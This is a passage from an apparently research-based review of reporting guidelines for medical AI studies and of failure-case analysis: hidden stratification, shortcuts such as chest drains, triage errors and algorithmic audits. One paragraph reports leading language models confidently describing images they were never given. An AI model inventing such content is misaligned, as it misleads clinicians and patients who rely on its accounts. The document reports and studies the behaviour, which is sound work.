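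"Incorrectly classified" is also narrower than CONSORT-AI's "performance error". An X-ray that the system could not read has no classification, so it would come under CLAIM's items on missing data and excluded examinations. Some imaging systems don't classify anything. If a system outlines a tumour before radiotherapy and draws the outline a centimetre too wide, the authors could argue that item 39 does not apply.

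These differences matter because an accuracy study of the X-ray system could reasonably follow STARD-AI, CLAIM or TRIPOD+AI. Under CLAIM, the researchers would have to say whether they had analysed the failures. Under STARD-AI, they could say nothing if they had not, and the main TRIPOD+AI checklist has no item on individual errors. A team with something to hide could choose its guideline accordingly, and a careful team might leave out the analysis because it had picked a different guideline.

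Specialty guides can reduce the confusion. For instance, *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* recommends STARD-AI for studies that detect root fractures and TRIPOD+AI for studies that predict how a lesion will behave. Following that advice does not guarantee that either kind of study will include an error analysis. Authors can also combine checklists. For early live studies, Vasey and colleagues suggest using DECIDE-AI together with the guideline for the study's design.

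### Subgroups

TRIPOD+AI has the strongest item on subgroup performance, item 23a. Suppose the 100 patients with a collapsed lung in the imagined study were 60 men and 40 women, and the system caught 55 of the men and 35 of the women. The researchers could satisfy the item by reporting a sensitivity of 92% for men (95% confidence interval 82% to 96%) and 88% for women (74% to 95%), along with the other performance measures for each group.

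The phrase "any key subgroups" in item 23a could mean every subgroup that matters or only those that the authors chose to examine. Item 23b supports the first, stricter reading. It covers differences between clusters such as hospitals or countries, and it begins with "If examined". Item 23a has no such condition, which suggests that authors should report on key subgroups whether or not they had planned to. However, Collins and colleagues do not prescribe how to evaluate a model, and the checklist does not define "key".

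Even on the stricter reading, authors have a lot of freedom in choosing which subgroups to report. The item's only example is sociodemographic groups. A report that gave separate results for men and women would appear to comply, although the X-ray system's main weakness might be images from portable machines. Readers would learn about that weakness only if the authors considered portable images a key subgroup, or if those images came mostly from one hospital and the authors had examined differences between hospitals.

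Several other TRIPOD+AI items help readers judge a comparison between groups. Authors describe known health inequalities, any methods they used to make the model fairer, and differences between demographic groups in the data. They also state whether they assessed the outcome in the same way for everyone. If doctors ordered fewer CT scans for older patients, for example, more of the collapsed lungs the system missed in that group would remain undiscovered, and its sensitivity for the group would look better than it was.

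The separate TRIPOD+AI checklist for abstracts calls for performance estimates with confidence intervals but does not mention subgroups. A paper can therefore comply fully even if a doctor who reads only the abstract sees a single overall figure.

The lack of an item on individual errors makes some sense for models that estimate risk. If a model gives a patient a 20% risk of dying in hospital and the patient dies, the prediction was not necessarily wrong, since about one in five such patients would be expected to die. Researchers have to judge the probabilities across many patients. But TRIPOD+AI also covers systems that turn a score into an alert, and the argument is weaker for them because a collapsed-lung alert for a patient without one is clearly an error.

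CONSORT-AI is much weaker on subgroups than on errors. Liu and colleagues write in their discussion that investigators "should also be encouraged to explore differences in performance and error rates" between population subgroups. None of the 14 items mentions this, so a completed checklist doesn't show whether investigators checked for such differences.

The general CONSORT list does ask authors to report any subgroup analyses they performed and to say which ones they planned in advance. In a randomised trial, however, these analyses usually compare the treatment's benefit across groups. A trial might find that the X-ray alert shortened the average wait equally for men and women, even though the system missed more collapsed lungs in women. Readers would therefore need the error rates for each sex as well as the waiting times.

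DECIDE-AI covers subgroups that the investigators chose in advance and asks for the reasons for choosing them. This makes it harder to search through dozens of groups and publish only the favorable results. An unexpected pattern, such as failures on portable images, does not fit under this item, but investigators could report it as an apparent cause in the list of errors. STARD-AI asks for any analysis of how accuracy varied, with planned comparisons distinguished from exploratory ones. CLAIM asks for the patients' demographic and clinical characteristics, but none of its 44 item titles refers to performance by subgroup.

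### Chatbots and other language models

When the CONSORT-AI experts chose their items, most medical AI detected, diagnosed or sorted cases. Liu and colleagues think this probably influenced the choice, and they expected to reassess the list as AI began to deliver treatment. Item 19 still applies to a trial of a therapy chatbot, but investigators would first have to decide what counts as an error in a conversation.

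CHART, a newer guideline, covers studies that test health advice from chatbots. Huo (2025) describes a 12-item checklist and a methods diagram. The developers reviewed existing studies, surveyed 531 people and held meetings of a 48-member expert panel. According to the EQUATOR Network's online library entry, *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, six journals published CHART simultaneously, and the BMJ published a separate explanation.

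*Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* lists potentially harmful responses among the things that should be reported completely under CHART. The researchers asked five chatbots 44 questions that parents might have about vitamin D deficiency in children. They coded the answers as safe or unsafe, then reviewed the unsafe ones for patterns. The coding gives a failure rate and the review is a simple form of failure-case analysis, so readers learn more than they would from an average accuracy score.

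According to the same study, CHART emphasizes identifying the exact model and archiving its responses. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, so an error rate published under that name may describe a model that patients can no longer use. An archive would let other doctors grade the responses again, which is particularly useful because doctors often disagree about whether an answer is acceptable.

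TRIPOD-LLM is for studies that develop or evaluate language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies in kidney medicine, used it to assess how well the studies reported their data, prompts and code, and whether they addressed fairness and bias. A reporting checklist doesn't test a study's quality, which the reviewers judged separately with an adapted version of QUADAS-2, a tool for assessing risk of bias in diagnostic accuracy studies.

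Further guidelines are being developed, including COREQ+LLM for qualitative research that uses language models. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* argues that TRIPOD-LLM, CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI do not meet the needs of such research. If a researcher had a model sort patient interviews by theme, for example, an error would distort the study's conclusions but would not directly affect anyone's treatment.

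### One silent trial report under each wording

Imagine a randomised trial of the X-ray system with 2,000 patients. Patients in the alert group waited a median of 50 minutes for treatment, compared with 65 in the other group. The report gives this result and lists infections and deaths, but omits the system's errors.

The authors could add only "We did not analyse the system's errors" to the report, or they could also give the reason: "because few patients had the CT scan needed to check its output". CONSORT-AI is the guideline meant for this report, but applying the wording of the others shows how much the guidelines differ.

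| Wording | Errors not mentioned | "Not done", without a reason | "Not done", with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI 19 | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
| DECIDE-AI 6a and 13a | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
| CLAIM 39 | Authors should answer "no" on the form | Authors should answer "no" on the form | "No", with the explanation that CLAIM encourages |
| STARD-AI 23 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
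| TRIPOD+AI 23a | No demand about individual errors | No demand about individual errors | No demand about individual errors |

SPIRIT-AI applies to the protocol rather than the report. If the protocol had included a plan for error analysis, a report that omitted the analysis would conflict with the protocol. If the protocol had justified having no plan, the authors could repeat that justification in the report.

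The strictness of an item also affects how easily others can enforce it. If a paper doesn't mention error analysis, an editor can see from the paper alone that it is missing something CONSORT-AI requires. The same omission breaks the STARD-AI rule only if the team analysed the errors and withheld the findings, for example because they were embarrassing. An outsider cannot tell whether the team did this or never analysed the errors at all.

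CONSORT-AI's do-or-justify rule has its own weakness, because it doesn't say what counts as a good reason. A lack of CT scans is a useful reason, since readers learn from it that nobody could have counted the missed collapsed lungs reliably. "Error analysis was outside the scope of this trial" merely restates the omission. "There were too few errors to analyse" leaves unclear how the authors knew, and a reviewer should ask them for the number. An assessor who checked only that a reason was given might accept all three.

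TRIPOD+AI's requirement concerns subgroups, so the imagined report's silence about errors would not violate it. But the report would fall short of item 23a if it gave the system's overall sensitivity and no figures for any key subgroup. Adding separate figures for men and women would satisfy TRIPOD+AI, at least on the looser reading of "key", but the silence about errors would still be a problem under CONSORT-AI.

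### Before the first patient

SPIRIT-AI comes closest to setting a rule for what to do before use, because investigators write the protocol before they enrol anyone. Item 22, however, covers errors to look for during the trial. Under another item, investigators should describe existing evidence about the system, published or unpublished, "or lack thereof", and consider whether it came from a similar use, setting and population. For the X-ray system, they might have to admit that all the earlier tests used images from fixed machines, although the trial would use a portable one in a resuscitation room.

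A protocol could state that nobody had ever analysed the system's errors and still satisfy SPIRIT-AI, provided that it also covered the plans for the trial. But funders, regulators and research ethics committees read protocols, and they can impose requirements that a checklist cannot. An ethics committee could refuse to approve the trial until the developers had reviewed the system's failures on archived images. It would then be requiring error analysis before use, helped by information that the protocol included because of SPIRIT-AI.

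DECIDE-AI has a similar item on how the system performed in earlier tests. Vasey and colleagues compared their first list of items with the information regulators commonly ask for. They deliberately did not tie the guideline to any regulatory process, partly because the rules differ between countries, and they warn that completing the checklist does not replace regulatory approval.

The strictest wording on errors therefore applies to trials and early live studies, where the system already affects patients' care. Researchers could find many of the same errors earlier by testing the system on archived X-rays, where missing a collapsed lung harms no patient. At that stage, STARD-AI asks for an error analysis only if the researchers chose to do one, and TRIPOD+AI does not ask for one.

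## Why overall accuracy can hide dangerous errors

A system that is accurate overall can still be dangerous for some of its patients. In the CONSORT-AI paper, Liu and colleagues argue that AI errors can be hard to foresee and could have catastrophic consequences if a faulty system came into wide use. They want trial reports to help readers judge when, and for which patients, a system is safe. Their argument has four premises:

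1. A system with good overall results can fail badly on some patients.
2. Such failures are hard to foresee.
3. A widely used system repeats them wherever it is installed.
4. The people who decide whether to use it depend on the published report.

If all four are true, a report that gives only an overall score leaves those people unable to protect the patients most at risk.

### How an average hides a weak group

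Suppose that 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, and an X-ray system catches 95% of the 900 cases imaged on fixed machines but only 50% of the 100 imaged on portable ones.

| Machine | Collapsed lungs | Caught | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 900 | 855 | 45 | 95% |
| Portable | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 905 | 95 | 90.5% |

Overall sensitivity (Se) is a weighted mean of the sensitivities in the groups. The weight w of each group is its share of the patients who have the condition:

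Se = w₁Se₁ + w₂Se₂ = (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.50) = 0.905

The system correctly identifies n₁Se₁ patients in one group and n₂Se₂ in the other, and dividing the sum by the total number of patients gives the formula. The formula works for any number of groups that don't overlap. Specificity works the same way, but is weighted by the number of patients in each group who don't have the condition.

Overall sensitivity is only 4.5 points below the figure for fixed machines, yet portable images account for more than half of the missed cases. A much worse system that caught all 900 cases on fixed machines but only 5 of the 100 on portable ones would also have an overall sensitivity of 90.5%. Testing more patients in the same proportions would make the 90.5% more precise but would not reveal the difference.

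Overall sensitivity also depends on the mix of patients. In an intensive care unit where half of the collapsed lungs appear on portable images, the same system in the table would have a sensitivity of 72.5%.

### Why the AUC is not such an average

The AUC compares pairs of patients, one with the condition and one without. When researchers pool two groups, the two patients in a pair may come from different groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, called the AUC for these mixed pairs the xAUC. With F for fixed machines and P for portable ones, the formula in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) becomes:

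AUC = a_F b_F AUC_F + a_P b_P AUC_P + a_F b_P xAUC_FP + a_P b_F xAUC_PF

Here, a is a group's share of the patients with a collapsed lung, and b is its share of the patients without one. xAUC_FP is the probability that a patient with a collapsed lung on a fixed machine scores higher than a patient without one on a portable machine, and xAUC_PF is the same probability with the machines swapped.

The overall AUC can be lower than the AUC in either group because it also compares sick patients in one group with healthy patients in the other. Suppose the system scores images from fixed machines 0.3 if there is a collapsed lung and 0.2 if there isn't, and images from portable machines 0.7 and 0.6. It ranks patients perfectly within each group, but it ranks every healthy patient on a portable machine above every sick patient on a fixed one. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the overall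 AUC is 0.75. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives a similar construction in which the overall AUC falls towards 0.5 as the number of equally large groups grows.

These mixed pairs matter if a hospital sorts all its X-rays into one queue by score, because the healthy patients on portable machines would be seen first. The AUCs for the separate groups would not show this, which is why *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) warns that comparing them can mislead.

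The overall AUC can also be much higher than the AUC in either group, which is more dangerous. For example, software might be unable to recognise a collapsed lung and only detect chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to let the air out. It would score an image 1 if there is a drain and 0 if there isn't. If 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, compared with 10% of other patients, we can pair each patient who has a collapsed lung with each patient who doesn't. In 72% of pairs, only the patient with the collapsed lung has a drain, and another 26% of pairs are ties, which count as half. The overall AUC is therefore 0.85, but it is 0.5, the same as guessing, both among patients with drains and among patients without them.

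### The chest-drain study

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a weakness of this kind in a real network. The network was trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The collection has labels for 14 conditions, including collapsed lung, but none for chest drains.

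A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled each test image as showing a drain or not, and the team measured the network's performance in each group.

| Patients | AUC | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
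| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

A drain is a common treatment for a collapsed lung, so a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that treated cases are usually benign, while untreated ones can be life-threatening. An alert is most useful before a doctor has found the problem, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images already had a drain. The network performed best on these treated cases, so its overall score hid its worse performance on the untreated ones.

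A reader cannot fully reconcile the three AUCs because the paper doesn't specify which patients without a collapsed lung the researchers compared with each group. If they had used the same patients for both groups, the overall AUC would have been about 0.91, the mean of 0.94 and 0.77 weighted 80 to 20.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the problem hidden stratification, because the low-scoring group had no label and the overall score concealed it. They blame the gap on a spurious correlation. Drains predicted collapsed lungs in the training data, but they are no help in finding a new case. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because doctors often let a small collapsed lung heal without a drain, so the images without drains may have been harder to read. The study of ink on moles could rule out that kind of explanation by comparing images of the same mole, but the chest-drain study made no such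 comparison. A hospital should worry about the AUC of 0.77 whatever the cause, but developers need to know the cause because removing drains from the training images would not help a network detect small collapses.

Hidden groups can also arise without a misleading clue. A hip-fracture network in the same study detected 98% of fractures overall but only about 90% of the subtle ones. A network for detecting bone and joint abnormalities had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap was unlikely to matter clinically because the disease rarely needs urgent attention.

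### Shortcuts in newer models

Some newer imaging models learn from X-rays together with their written reports. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. Five detected collapsed lungs better when there was a chest drain, scoring 0.09 to 0.30 higher on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, was no better than guessing at detecting collapsed lungs in another dataset.

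*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) followed up on one of the five, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller difference. The researchers kept the part of the model that processes images and trained new classifiers on top of it. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. However, another network had supplied the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and of the five images the researchers inspected, three marked "no drain" contained one. The classifiers were also overconfident, and their confidence rose in the later layers of the network, where earlier experiments had found signs of reliance on small objects in an image. The drain shortcut therefore probably persists, but its size seems to depend on how developers train and use the model.

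General-purpose language models that accept images can take a different shortcut by working out the answer from the wording of the question. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 got 66% right with the pictures and 38% without them, when guessing would give 20%. When the researchers replaced each picture in 40 questions with one that made a different option correct, GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83% to 52%, although some of the new pictures may have been harder to interpret.

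Benchmarks can reward models for answering without using the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. It beat radiologists by more than 10% on average without access to any X-rays. This is mainly evidence that the test was badly designed, and it doesn't prove that larger models ignore images when they have them.

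The researchers also asked leading models about images they had not supplied, and the models confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average. If a patient's skin photo failed to upload, such a model might report a melanoma instead of asking for the photo again. The researchers tested models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced.

### Are the errors hard to foresee?

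Doctors know a good deal about the mistakes other doctors make. Liu and colleagues write in their audit paper that 60% to 70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception. A radiologist may overlook something subtle, search only part of the image, or stop looking after finding one abnormality. Liu and colleagues argue that AI doesn't make the last two mistakes, so a system as accurate as a radiologist will probably fail on different patients. For example, violet ink in an image could lead an AI system to diagnose cancer, but it would be unlikely to mislead a radiologist.

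The contrast is less clear for language models. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven leading systems 32 real cases and found that they did stop reading an image at the first finding. The systems also gave their wrong answers fluently and without expressing doubt. The study is weak evidence of how often this happens, because the cases were deliberately difficult and one of the researchers works for a company that invites AI developers to test their models on these cases. Still, it shows that some AI errors resemble familiar human ones.

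Even a sensible test can miss a failure if it includes only textbook cases. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's consumer health tool how urgently patients in written cases needed care. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis in all 128 responses. In another set of emergencies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses, when the patient should have gone straight to an emergency department. Of these 33 errors, 28 concerned a patient with worsening asthma.

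The figure of 33 out of 64 is a poor estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it comes from only four written cases, each tested in 16 variants. They gave six other leading models the basic version of each case with the original instructions. The models underestimated the urgency in 8 of 48 responses, and all 8 concerned one version of the asthma case. When the models could answer in their own words, the rate rose to 50%, but all of those answers recommended care the same day. The measured error rate therefore depends heavily on the test, but the errors were again concentrated in a few cases.

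More recent models also do worse on the cases where mistakes are most dangerous. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 study of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4.7% of all responses and 8.0% of those about high-risk cases. Grok 4.1 did so in 13.3% and 22.0%. Some of the gap between all cases and high-risk cases is inevitable, because a model cannot underestimate the urgency of a case that needs no care.

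Developers can therefore fairly call a failure hard to foresee the first time it appears, but that is a poor excuse once someone has published it. After the chest-drain study, any developer of a collapsed-lung detector could have been expected to check for drains.

### The same error in many hospitals

Doctors and drugs also fail more often in some cases than in others. One radiologist may be weak on portable images, and a drug that helps most patients may harm a few. This is a reason to hold AI to the standards that already apply elsewhere, including reporting harms.

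AI systems also differ from drugs in ways that make their errors more important to report. Liu and colleagues point out in the audit paper that every patient who takes a drug gets the same chemical, though patients respond to it differently. An AI system's output can vary because of something irrelevant to the disease, such as ink on the skin, so knowing how the disease works may not be enough to predict who will be harmed.

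Doctors also differ from one another. If two radiologists each miss 10% of collapsed lungs and their errors are independent, only 1% will get past both. Real radiologists tend to struggle with the same difficult images, so the true figure would be higher, but a second reader still helps. A second copy of an X-ray system that misses 10% would miss the same 10%. If 200 hospitals install that system, a patient whose collapsed lung it misses at one would get the same wrong answer at the others.

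Language models are less consistent. ChatGPT Health underestimated the asthma case in 28 of 32 responses, but a dangerous complication of diabetes in only 5 of 32. Even an occasional error can affect many people in a widely used system. *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (Digital Health, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that around 40 million American adults use it for health advice each day. At that scale, an error in one consultation out of 100,000 would happen about 400 times a day.

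Wide use of a model also has an advantage. Once someone finds a failure mode, the developer can correct it everywhere with one update, which is much faster than retraining every radiologist.

There is less evidence that such failures have been catastrophic. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 systematic review, found that the tools underestimated urgency in 2% to 17.2% of assessments, but no study reported a serious adverse event attributable to the AI. A study of 581 assessments could find no serious harm even if the true rate were about one in 200, so studies of this size could easily miss rare harm.

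A fair comparison also requires knowing how well doctors do on the same patients. A system that catches half of the collapsed lungs on portable images is an improvement if radiologists catch only 40% of them. In the audit paper, Liu and colleagues suggest using known human error rates as a benchmark when weighing a system's risks and benefits. An overall human error rate would be a poor benchmark for a group on which the system does poorly, since doctors may find those patients difficult too.

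### What a hospital can find out for itself

Regulators can ask a company for data that isn't in the published report, and a hospital can run the system on its own archived X-rays before switching it on. Local testing may reveal problems with the hospital's own machines better than any paper can.

Rare failures are hard for a single hospital to detect. If a hospital sees 50 collapsed lungs a year and a failure mode affects 2% of them, it can expect one such case a year, and its staff would have little chance of recognising a pattern. The developers, who might have thousands of cases from many hospitals, could recognise the pattern and warn everyone. Hospitals therefore depend on published reports most for learning about rare failures.

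### Would a randomised trial be enough?

A randomised trial measures whether patients do better with the system than without it, so its result already includes the effects of all the system's errors and of how doctors respond to them. If the benefit is large, a list of those errors may seem unimportant.

The history of earlier software for reading mammograms supports this objection. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) reports that American screening programmes used this software widely in the 1990s and 2000s after it did well in preclinical tests. It did not benefit patients and may have harmed them. A trial could have shown this directly, whereas a review of errors on archived images might not have.

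But trials are slow, expensive and commercially risky, and Oakden-Rayner considers it implausible that they will cover the many systems already in use or in development. Most hospitals will therefore have to judge these systems without trial results.

A trial result is also an average. Suppose an X-ray alert shortens the wait by 20 minutes for 900 patients. It misses collapsed lungs in another 100, who wait 40 minutes longer because flagged patients go first. The average wait is still 14 minutes shorter, so the trial is a success. A hospital that knew about the 100 patients could keep the benefit and have a radiologist read their images first.

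Rare failures may not occur in a trial at all. If a failure affects one patient in 1,000, a trial in which 1,000 patients have their X-rays read with the system's help has a 37% chance of including no cases. So although a good trial result is a strong reason to use a system, it is only weak evidence that the system is safe for everyone.

### Will clinicians catch the errors?

Most of these systems advise a doctor, who can overrule them. This protects patients only if doctors recognise wrong advice, and experiments suggest that they often don't. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

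| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In one experiment, even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI suggested a wrong answer. The experiment probably doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals, because the AI was simulated and no real patient depended on the answers.

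*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, describes a simulation in which correct AI advice greatly helped 223 health professionals, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review adds that AI explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Training may offer some protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, residents with more training were much less prone to this bias (odds ratio 0.09), but only 20 residents took part.

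Doctors can also trust AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Telling doctors to be more sceptical of everything an AI suggests could therefore deprive patients of some of AI's benefits.

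Doctors need to know when to be sceptical of a system, and they can learn this from a failure report. A radiologist who knows that a system often misses collapsed lungs in patients without a drain can check those images more carefully. An overall AUC of 0.87 doesn't show which images need that extra care. It is still unclear whether such a warning would have helped the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

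## How a failure-case analysis is carried out

The medical algorithmic audit, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a procedure for finding patterns of failure that radiologists should be warned about, such as the missing chest drains. They adapted it from a framework by Raji and colleagues for organisations that audit their own AI. It has five steps, and some of the tasks differ between developers and hospitals.

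| Step | Developers | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Define the intended use | Check that its own plans fit the intended use, and decide what the system should improve |
| Mapping | List risks known from the training data and earlier tests, published or not | List risks in its own routine, such as unusual patients or images |
| Collecting documents and data | Describe the training and test data | Describe the data from its own patients |
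| Testing | Review errors, test subgroups, try to make the system fail | The same, as far as its access to the system allows |
| Reflection | Retrain the system, move its threshold, or change its instructions or intended use | Add human checks, limit the system's use, or withdraw it |

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) applied this procedure to a hip-fracture detector in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. They knew of no earlier published audit of a medical AI system.

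### The hip-fracture detector before the audit

Doctors cannot settle the diagnosis from the first X-ray in up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture. To help with this, the team trained a neural network on 45,786 images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 4,861 of which showed a fracture. They kept another 4,577 images from other patients for testing, all from the emergency department and including 640 fractures. The reference standard combined X-ray reports, later scans and surgical records, and surgeons had operated on 91% of the fractures. The team left out hips with metal implants, which the network could not handle and which made up more than a quarter of the hospital's hip images.

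Five radiologists then read 400 of the test images, half of them with a fracture. The network's AUC was 0.994 and theirs was 0.969. The team had set the network's threshold at 0.62, aiming to match the most sensitive human reader. At that threshold, the network had 95.5% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, while no doctor in the study exceeded 94.5% and 97.5%.

The comparison slightly disadvantaged the radiologists because they could answer "likely fracture, needs further imaging", which the main analysis counted as failing to find the fracture. When the team counted it as a positive answer, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, much closer to the network's. However, the team points out that forcing a choice does not reflect normal practice.

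The next test used 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them fractured. The AUC remained high, at 0.980, but at the threshold of 0.62, sensitivity fell to 75%, so the network missed 10 of the 40 fractures. Specificity was 100%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that the system would be unusable at Stanford with that threshold. With only 40 fractures, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, but even 86% is well below the Adelaide figure.

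Oakden-Rayner writes in the thesis that the team had no "reasonable explanation" for the drop, because a model that keeps its AUC in a new hospital seems likely to keep its sensitivity too. But sensitivity can fall while the AUC holds, since the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the Stanford images all scored lower than similar images from Adelaide, the fractures could still rank above the healthy hips even though many of them fell below the 0.62 threshold. The perfect specificity fits this account, but the account doesn't explain why the scores would be lower.

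Lowering the threshold to 0.0001 brought sensitivity at Stanford back to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%. The team chose that value after seeing the Stanford results, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new patients. A hospital that bought the system would need its own X-rays with known diagnoses to find a threshold that works there.

### Scoping and mapping

The auditor starts scoping by writing down the intended use, which regulators require developers to state. It covers what the system detects, in which patients, and who acts on the result. The Adelaide system detects fractures near the top of the thigh bone. A positive result leads to admission under the orthopaedic team and, if necessary, more imaging. The auditor also writes down the intended impact, which for the Adelaide system included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. Two hospitals may want different things from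 the same software, so a result that one regards as a failure may matter little to the other. Finally, the auditor lists outcomes so severe that they should never happen. Liu and colleagues give surgery on the wrong limb as an example from ordinary medical safety.

Mapping relies on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from engineering. The auditor diagrams the whole process and asks at each stage what could go wrong, why, and with what effect. For an X-ray system, the process begins before the software receives the image and ends after the doctor has acted on the output. A technician might crop the image badly, the network might miss a fracture, or the alert might arrive after the patient has gone home. Identifying these failures requires knowledge of both the algorithm and the emergency department, which is one reason Liu and colleagues want developers and hospital staff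 to do the audit together.

The auditor then gives each risk a risk priority number (RPN). Engineers usually calculate it by multiplying three scores:

RPN = S × O × D

S is how severe the effects are, O is how often the failure is likely to occur, and D reflects how well existing checks would detect it in time. The hip-fracture audit scored only severity and occurrence, each from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant a catastrophe, such as injury, death or an extreme loss of trust, and 1 meant no injury and no need for anyone to intervene. An occurrence of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months.

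Some invented scores for a hip-fracture detector show how the ranking works:

| Risk | Severity | Occurrence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fracture, patient goes home | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| False alarm leads to an unnecessary CT scan | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| System rejects a hip with an implant, and a radiologist reads it as usual | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Left and right hips swapped, surgeon operates on the wrong one | 4 | 1 | 4 |

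The last two risks tie, although one is harmless and the other should never happen. Multiplying the scores has no firm justification because they are only ranks, and a catastrophe is not necessarily four times as bad as a nuisance. Liu and colleagues accept that the product is arbitrary. They say that it does not measure safety and that auditors should not set a cut-off for acceptable risk. Auditors use it to decide which risks to investigate first and as a baseline for the next audit. Outcomes on the "never" list therefore need attention whatever their product.

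### Collecting documents and data

In the third step, the auditor gathers the intended-use statement, the risk analysis, earlier evaluations, and a description of the model and its version. The auditor also needs a diagram of every step between taking the image and feeding it to the network, including where someone discards bad images.

Liu and colleagues give the training data a low priority. A deep network can make almost no errors on the images it learned from and still do badly on others, so an auditor learns little from its training errors. A description of the training images is more useful, and a company can supply one without handing over valuable data. If the description shows that few patients had bone disease, the auditor knows to test the model on such patients.

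The most useful starting point for a failure-case analysis is a set of cases with the system's outputs and the correct answers. Researchers usually have one, but a hospital already using the system often does not, because nobody routinely establishes the true diagnosis of every patient. The hospital may have to rely on incident reports and complaints from staff, which will miss errors that nobody noticed.

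### Reviewing the errors one by one

Testing can begin with groups that the auditor defines in advance. Some are based on attributes already in the data, such as age and sex. Others depend on the task and often require new labels. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023) reports that companies' submissions to the US regulator also break results down by imaging equipment and by the type or size of the disease.

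For the hip audit, a radiologist labelled each fracture by its location and by how far the bone had shifted. The network did about as well as the radiologists, or better, in every group except the nine subtle fractures, where its AUC was 0.964 and theirs was 0.982. Nine cases are too few to establish a real difference, but doctors most need help with subtle fractures. The team had no data on race or ethnicity, so it could not test those groups.

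Exploratory error analysis works in the other direction, starting with the errors and looking for a group they share. The auditor compares every false negative and false positive with correctly classified images to see what the errors have in common. In Adelaide, the network misread only ten of the 400 images (2.5%). The radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that several showed abnormal bones or joints. To calculate an error rate for abnormal hips, the team also needed to know how many the network had read correctly, so they went back through all 400 images and found six abnormal hips in total. These patients had severe deformities of the ball of the hip joint or Paget's disease, which disrupts the normal renewal of bone. The network had misread three of the six, missing two fractures and raising one false alarm.

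| Hips | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal bones or joints | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| All others | 394 | 7 | 1.8% |
| Total | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |

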